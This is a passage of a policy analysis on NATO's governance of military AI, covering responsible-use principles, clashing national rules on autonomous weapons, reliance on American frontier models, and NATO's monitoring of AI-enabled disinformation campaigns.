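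The last row is only weak evidence that NATO has abandoned its principles. The Ankara declaration has six paragraphs and covers AI in half a sentence, which also mentions a shared "warfighting cloud". Even the Washington Declaration, with 38 paragraphs, refers to the principles only once. The Ankara declaration also leaves out DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund, and that doesn't suggest NATO's leaders have abandoned those. Still, including "responsibly" would have added only one word, and the leaders did include "powerful".

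The Alliance Digital Strategy is better evidence because it is long enough to allow precise wording. NATO describes it as the top-level document for its digital policy, with a vision that extends to 2035. The strategy requires "consideration" of the principles, which is clearly weaker than requiring compliance, since a project team could consider a principle and then decide against it. But it also lists "adhering to principles of responsible use" among NATO's priorities and calls for staff training in the responsible use of AI, so NATO probably did not mean to downgrade the principles.

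I put more weight on what NATO plans to measure. Of the strategy's few performance indicators, the one on AI tracks gains in operational effectiveness. Others cover cloud services, interoperability, security and privacy controls, and staff training. None tracks compliance with the principles, although NATO says later plans will add more indicators. A manager who has to report on effectiveness every year, but on responsible use only in a self-assessment, will tend to put more effort into effectiveness.

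The strategy binds the NATO Enterprise but is advice for the Allies, except when a country joins a shared network for a NATO-led operation. It then becomes mandatory for that country, so that forces and systems can work together from the start. NATO can therefore set conditions for entry to its networks.

### Two Allies with different rules on one system

Suppose one Ally requires a human to authorise every lethal strike, and another lets its weapons attack on their own inside an area that a commander has approved. The first Ally's drone detects an enemy artillery piece and passes its position over a shared network. Seconds later, the gun is destroyed by the second Ally's loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Both countries may have followed their own rules and all six NATO principles, yet the first has helped carry out a kind of strike that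 it forbids its own forces to make.

In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) uses a case of this kind to argue that NATO has agreed on "principles, not thresholds". The principles require an Ally's systems to be accountable and governable, but they don't specify whose rule applies when two Allies' systems act together within the same second. If the strike is a mistake, responsibility could lie with the country that owned the weapon, the country that supplied the sensor data, or the commander who configured the network, and NATO has not designated any of them in advance. Oktenli adds that a commander can't settle the matter during the attack, because the sequence is automated to act faster than a commander can decide.

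Allies disagree about autonomous weapons. Oktenli cites the 2021 German coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control, and the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". The German example is somewhat dated because that coalition left office in 2025. Allies also disagree about terms. NATO expert bodies have used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the United States rejects.

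The Allies intended NATO's principles of responsible use only as a baseline, so each country's law still governs its own forces, and the laws of war apply to all of them. NATO has also fought under differing national rules before. In Afghanistan, many governments restricted what their troops could do, and commanders planned around these restrictions, known as caveats.

This works well as long as each country controls its own weapons from start to finish, but less well in the case above, where one country supplies the information and another the explosive. Commanders in Afghanistan usually had time to check whose troops could take on a task, but an automated system acting within seconds would need that information built in. I think Oktenli is right that there is a gap, though he describes it as foreseeable and not yet a crisis.

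He proposes that each Ally declare its threshold in machine-readable form. A shared system would then apply the strictest threshold among the participants and log which one it used, and Allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. This would spare 32 governments from having to agree on a single rule, which they almost certainly couldn't do. NATO could also make the declaration a condition of joining a network, as it already does with technical standards.

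The drawback is that one cautious Ally could slow the others down. During a missile salvo, requiring a person to approve each interception might lead to more deaths. The Allies would probably need separate thresholds for defence against incoming weapons and for attacks on people, and some governments would be reluctant to reveal either.

### The United States and Europe

The United States used to be the main promoter of responsible military AI within the alliance. In late 2024, under President Biden, the Pentagon was building a library of interactive guides, some intended for allies, on developing AI safely, ethically and legally, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*.

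The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that the second Trump administration has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI strategy. It points to the Pentagon's new AI strategy and to National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which calls for faster military adoption of advanced AI and for protecting American models from Chinese influence. ICDS thinks Europeans can no longer safely assume, as they had, that weapons they buy from the United States will continue to comply with the shared principles.

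The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy largely bears out this description. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in it that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI that does not always do what its users intend. But American policy contains a more specific procedure than anything in NATO's principles. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires named senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A NATO principle that assigns no reviewer may constrain a weapons programme less than this requirement does.

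The American case for speed is also fairly strong, particularly in cyber defence. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment. Zorz reported that the team's researchers checked the findings on real systems and that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already seen. If CERT Polska had spent a year on a review before using the models, the attackers would have had another year. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued similarly before the Ankara summit that Allies can have every capability their adversaries have if they move first.

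This argument is weaker for targeting, where a mistake may kill the people in a wrongly flagged building rather than waste an engineer's afternoon on a wrongly flagged software bug. It would make sense for NATO to review AI for targeting more carefully than AI for finding bugs, but the published principles apply to both in the same words. ICDS itself wants European Allies to speed up their use of military AI, provided they do it coherently and safely, so Europe is not simply on the side of delay.

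### Dependence on American models

Allies also disagree about who controls access to the best models. In early June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity models and barred foreign nationals from using them. This caused a worldwide shutdown that lasted 18 days, until Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. By then, Anthropic had widened its access programme to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The White House also limited the release of OpenAI's then-latest model to a small group of approved American firms.

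NATO gained its access to OpenAI's models despite all this, so Washington is evidently willing to share some of them. But the June episode shows NCIA that if its analysts come to rely on an American model to find flaws in NATO's networks, Washington could take it away within days. The State Department has urged every ally to adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but has not settled who decides which capabilities to trust. The leaders did not address the dispute in the Ankara declaration. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, had predicted they would not, saying that Allies avoid formally discussing topics on which they lack consensus.

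Dependence could also make the traceability principle harder to apply, because governments cannot review software they are not allowed to inspect. *NATO's digital arsenal*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes the Government Reference Architecture, a nominally open-source American software system for operating drones. In interviews, staff at two European drone makers said they had not seen the code for substantial parts of it. If their governments can't see it either, they can't verify what the software does on their own drones. The two companies have a commercial interest in the matter, but the Allies could easily check the claim by asking for the code.

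American export rules can also restrict how other countries fight. Britain and France gave Ukraine cruise missiles that relied on US-controlled planning software and data, and Ukraine initially could not fire them at targets inside Russia without US approval.

ECFR proposes that all participating governments should be able to read the code of shared military software, and that an independent multinational body should certify and distribute it. If the United States refuses, Europe and its closest partners would have to build their own system. ECFR concedes that this would be expensive and that no Ally has matched the American lead. For now, NATO's own purchasing rules favor existing products, which for advanced AI will usually be American. Under the Alliance Digital Strategy, NATO bodies that cannot obtain a capability as a service should first adopt what NATO or its members already own, then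 buy off the shelf, and build something new only as a last resort.

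## What is NATO doing about AI-enabled disinformation?

NATO monitors hostile information campaigns, partly with AI, warns its members about them and responds publicly to some. But it cannot order social media companies to remove anything, and it has published very little about whether its efforts work. Since 2025 the United States has also withdrawn from much of the joint work on foreign disinformation, though mostly outside NATO.

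### Two texts from the same day

The Washington Declaration's promise to "analyse and counter" hostile disinformation and misinformation does not mention AI. In the declaration, NATO's leaders said they had already improved their alerts and joint responses, particularly in strategic communication (coordinated public messaging). They also repeated that hybrid operations, which combine means such as sabotage, cyberattacks and propaganda, could amount to an armed attack and trigger the alliance's mutual defence clause. They did not say whether propaganda alone could do so.

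NATO's revised AI strategy was its first to name AI-enabled information operations as a concern. It listed them alongside disinformation and technologically facilitated gender-based violence, such as faked sexual images of a woman in politics. It warned that these "might affect the outcome of elections", divide the alliance, and demoralise societies and armed forces during a conflict. The strategy then called for foresight and scenario planning, but neither it nor the Washington Summit Declaration promised any specific action against AI-enabled disinformation.

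### What generative AI changes

Generative AI mainly makes propaganda cheaper to produce. Someone who wanted a hundred versions of a false story in Polish, Romanian and French used to need writers who knew those languages. A language model can write them in minutes, without the clumsy grammar that often gave foreign campaigns away. It can tailor each version to farmers, pensioners or soldiers, and a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. Other models produce fake evidence, such as a recording of a minister's voice.

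C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation detection firm Alethea, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer disinformation services. The cost of distribution has probably not fallen as much, because a campaign still needs real people to see its material.

### Campaigns that have used AI

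The best-documented case is DCWeekly.org, a website that BBC journalists and Clemson University researchers exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators adopted AI. They examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that output doubled while the articles stayed about as persuasive, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. This is good evidence that AI helped the operators produce more, but not that more people changed their minds, since more articles don't necessarily attract more readers.

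A second pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, makes fakes with free AI tools. Its operators email examples to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and ask them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. They apparently want a real outlet to show the material, even if only to debunk it. A public rebuttal from NATO could therefore give the operators the audience they want.

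NATO's *Algorithmic invasions* (2025) describes Romania's 2024 presidential election, which the country's constitutional court annulled, as a case of an Ally undermined through "algorithm-driven social media manipulation". These algorithms decide which posts people see, and fake accounts can exploit them with posts that humans wrote, so the case is a warning about platforms more than about generative AI.

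Russia also uses Chinese AI to spread falsehoods about the war in Ukraine, according to *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026). Ukraine is not an Ally, but the same tools would work against one, and safeguards at American AI companies would not prevent their use.

### Does AI-made content change opinions?

Experiments increasingly suggest that AI can persuade people, at least in conversation. However, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no advantage for AI over ordinary campaigning. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assigned 5,267 people to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds, or receive a placebo. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The advert was more persuasive than the chatbot by a negligible 0.001 percentage points. This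 was reassuring because campaign adverts usually have small effects, but the chatbot ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

Other results are less reassuring. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that earlier studies had found AI could shift attitudes by 10 percentage points or more. It measured behaviour as well as attitudes, and found that conversations with AI also had sizable effects on political actions. Two months later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. These findings do not necessarily contradict the 2025 experiment, because beating an expert in a written exchange is a different test from beating a short video.

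The findings from these experiments are hard to apply directly to the Russian campaigns. The participants had agreed to take part and were paying attention to a chatbot, whereas DCWeekly published articles, which most people would scroll past. To get the larger effects, a hostile state would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

The experiments may also miss part of the harm. NATO points out that some campaigns aim to confuse people or wear them out until they disengage, and a survey about the minimum wage would not measure those effects. No public study seems to have shown that AI-made content decided an election in an Allied country, so the "might" in NATO's strategy is about right.

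### How NATO monitors and responds

On 18 October 2024, three months after the summit, defence ministers endorsed a policy on what NATO calls information threats. It defines these as "intentional, harmful, manipulative and coordinated activities" by state or non-state actors. The definition leaves out misinformation, or falsehoods spread without malice, although NATO leaders had used that word in July. The policy also connects the summit declaration with the revised AI strategy by committing NATO to study how hostile actors use AI and to use AI-enabled tools in its own monitoring.

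The most detailed account of NATO's monitoring is *The fight against information threats at NATO*, a French Ministry of the Armed Forces interview with Marie-Doha Besancenot, then NATO's head of public diplomacy. In 2024 she set up a task force of about ten people, who met weekly. It included communications analysts, intelligence staff and staff from NATO's crisis centre, who could check whether a surge of online activity coincided with a cyberattack or a physical incident. Some of the task force's software searched for keywords, and some used AI to group social media accounts by how they interacted and to trace how a story moved from one group to another. Besancenot did not name the software, but said it covered social media, including Telegram, and 110 million websites a day.

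If hundreds of new accounts started sharing a fake recording in which a NATO general says the alliance would not defend Estonia, NATO's analysts would assess the actor, the behaviour of the accounts, the content, the degree of spread and the effect. NATO would probably ignore the recording if it stayed among conspiracy theorists, but if it reached groups with more moderate views, the analysts could recommend that the Secretary General rebut it.

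Meanwhile, the NATO Rapid Response Group, a voluntary network of NATO staff and national experts, could warn other governments. Its first conference, in Brussels, included a tabletop exercise and brought in the EU, civil society and industry, according to HCSS's *Looking back at the first NATO Rapid Response Group Conference*. After the campaign, NATO and the Allies would study which weaknesses it had exploited.

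NATO also tries to counter false stories before they spread, which it calls "pre-bunking". For example, it publishes the schedule of its military exercises well in advance, which makes it harder to pass off an exercise as preparation for an attack.

The tools that Besancenot described show how a story spreads, and NATO does not appear to have announced any tool for detecting whether a machine made it. This is reasonable, since a network of fake accounts is a threat whether people or machines write its posts. But Besancenot said that coordination and a mass of similar stories reveal a campaign. These signs may become harder to see because generative AI can word every post differently and give every account its own personality.

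The NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited strategic communication centre in Riga, planned a training exercise for October 2026 in which AI agents would help simulate how audiences react to hostile campaigns. This would let staff test responses without experimenting on the public, though simulated audiences may not behave like real ones.

NATO does not seem to have published how many alerts the Rapid Response Group has sent, how quickly governments acted on them, or whether its rebuttals reached the people who had seen the original falsehoods.

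### The projects with Indo-Pacific partners

At the 2024 Washington summit, NATO and four non-member partners (Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea) launched joint projects on military healthcare for Ukraine, cyber defence, disinformation and technology such as AI. NATO's *Relations with partners in the Indo-Pacific region*, updated on 3 September 2026, mentions the disinformation project but reports no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

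Cyber defence has had more follow-up. The partners and the Allies agreed in March 2026 to hold more exchanges between experts, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO, Indo-Pacific partners pledge deeper cyber defence ties in Prague*. The visible activity on disinformation is mostly talk. The Strategist's *New research hub assesses shared security challenges in the Indo-Pacific and Euro-Atlantic* reports that Boris Ruge, a senior NATO official, gave the keynote at the launch of a research network for think tanks and universities in the four countries, where he and the panellists discussed countering disinformation through public diplomacy. The United States Studies Centre in Australia judges that the partnership as a whole has struggled to get beyond dialogue.

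### Who can act against the platforms

NATO can complain to social media companies, but it has no authority to fine them or make them act. Researchers who tracked Operation Overload said Bluesky had suspended 65% of the operation's fake accounts on its platform but X had taken "minimal action", according to Reader Supported News.

The EU can regulate online platforms through its Digital Services Act, which puts duties on those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and incorporates a code of conduct on disinformation (De Agostini, 2025, *Parting ways?*). The act does not apply in the nine Allies outside the EU, which include the United States, Britain and Türkiye.

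Individual countries do most of the other work. France's Viginum agency investigates foreign manipulation online, and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency has a similar mandate. Besancenot said that Allies had reached different levels of maturity, so a citizen's protection depends a lot on the country. NATO can spread good practice among Allies, but the Washington Declaration calls resilience "a national responsibility" as well as a collective commitment.

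### Should a military alliance police speech?

NATO (2024) says it protects freedom of speech by focusing on manipulative behaviour instead of content. The distinction matters because many people would be uneasy about a military alliance judging what citizens say, especially about the alliance itself. NATO has also largely stopped using the word "disinformation", partly because people now apply it to opinions they dislike. It has no power to delete posts or punish their authors.

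Still, behaviour and opinion are hard to separate in practice. Besancenot said the most common hostile stories portray NATO as an aggressive organisation tied to the arms trade. Many people in Allied countries sincerely believe something like that. A campaign differs from a widespread opinion because it is coordinated, but NATO tracks these stories from the moment they emerge, when analysts may not yet know whether anyone is coordinating them.

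The monitoring also measures NATO's reputation and the success of its own messages. When asked for an example of a campaign to correct hostile narratives, Besancenot described a television documentary about Bulgaria's accession to NATO, which the alliance produced after polls showed that its image there had worsened. That is ordinary public relations, harmless enough but not a defence against manipulation. NATO does not appear to have published what it records about individual citizens or who checks this. Doing so would give it a stronger answer to its critics.

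### What the change in US policy has affected

The US government now makes a version of the free speech objection, mainly against the EU. It describes European efforts against disinformation as censorship, and in August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules "discriminate" against American companies, De Agostini writes. The US government also planned an online portal to help Europeans get around content restrictions. In *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026), Human Rights Watch replied that the European rules require platforms to deal with illegal content and are not censorship.

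The Trump administration has clearly damaged joint work outside NATO. It closed the State Department office that exposed Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and cut similar teams at the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. In September 2025 it ended agreements on countering disinformation with 22 European and African countries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump administration ends Biden-era anti-disinformation pact with European allies* (2025). In January 2026 it withdrew the United States, a founding member, from Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that studies hybrid threats and works with NATO but is not part of it.

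The effect inside NATO is harder to establish. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon would leave about 200 posts unfilled as postings ended, mostly at NATO's 30 expert centres. Defence24's *The U.S. is sharply reducing its presence in NATO* reported that the United States was leaving about a dozen of these centres by June 2026. The article names the centres on terrorism in Ankara and energy security in Vilnius but gives no full list, so it is unclear whether the Riga centre is affected. No public record shows whether American experts still take part in the Rapid Response Group.

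NATO has cut its communications staff. Secretary General Mark Rutte planned to dissolve the Public Diplomacy Division, which had led the task force, and move most of its work to other divisions, according to Harici's *NATO chief introduces ‘DOGE’-style reforms ahead of Trump summit*. Besancenot left in March 2025, and NATO had not replaced her by June. LRT's *NATO reform* reported that the division had disbanded its Russian-language team that countered Russian propaganda on social media, and that NATO would stop funding outside projects. Less than a year earlier, ministers had endorsed a policy that aimed to increase support for civil society and independent media.

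Gerlinde Niehus, who worked at NATO for more than 25 years, told LRT that she saw a "US-driven political agenda" behind the cuts. Lithuania's ambassador to NATO, Darius Jauniškis, called this speculation and said that Rutte wanted a more efficient organisation. The cuts fit either explanation, but they leave NATO with fewer people for work that its ministers had just called a matter of national security.

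NATO's leaders mentioned hybrid threats but not disinformation in their Ankara declaration of July 2026. The text is so short that the omission proves little, though American objections would have made stronger wording difficult. NATO continues to work on disinformation under the hybrid label. In October, allies, partners, the EU and companies met in Bucharest to discuss Russia's hybrid activities (NATO, 2026). At a symposium in Rome on 24 November, Deputy Secretary General Radmila Shekerinska called for closer cooperation with the private sector and civil society (NATO, 2026), about a year after NATO was due to stop funding outside projects.
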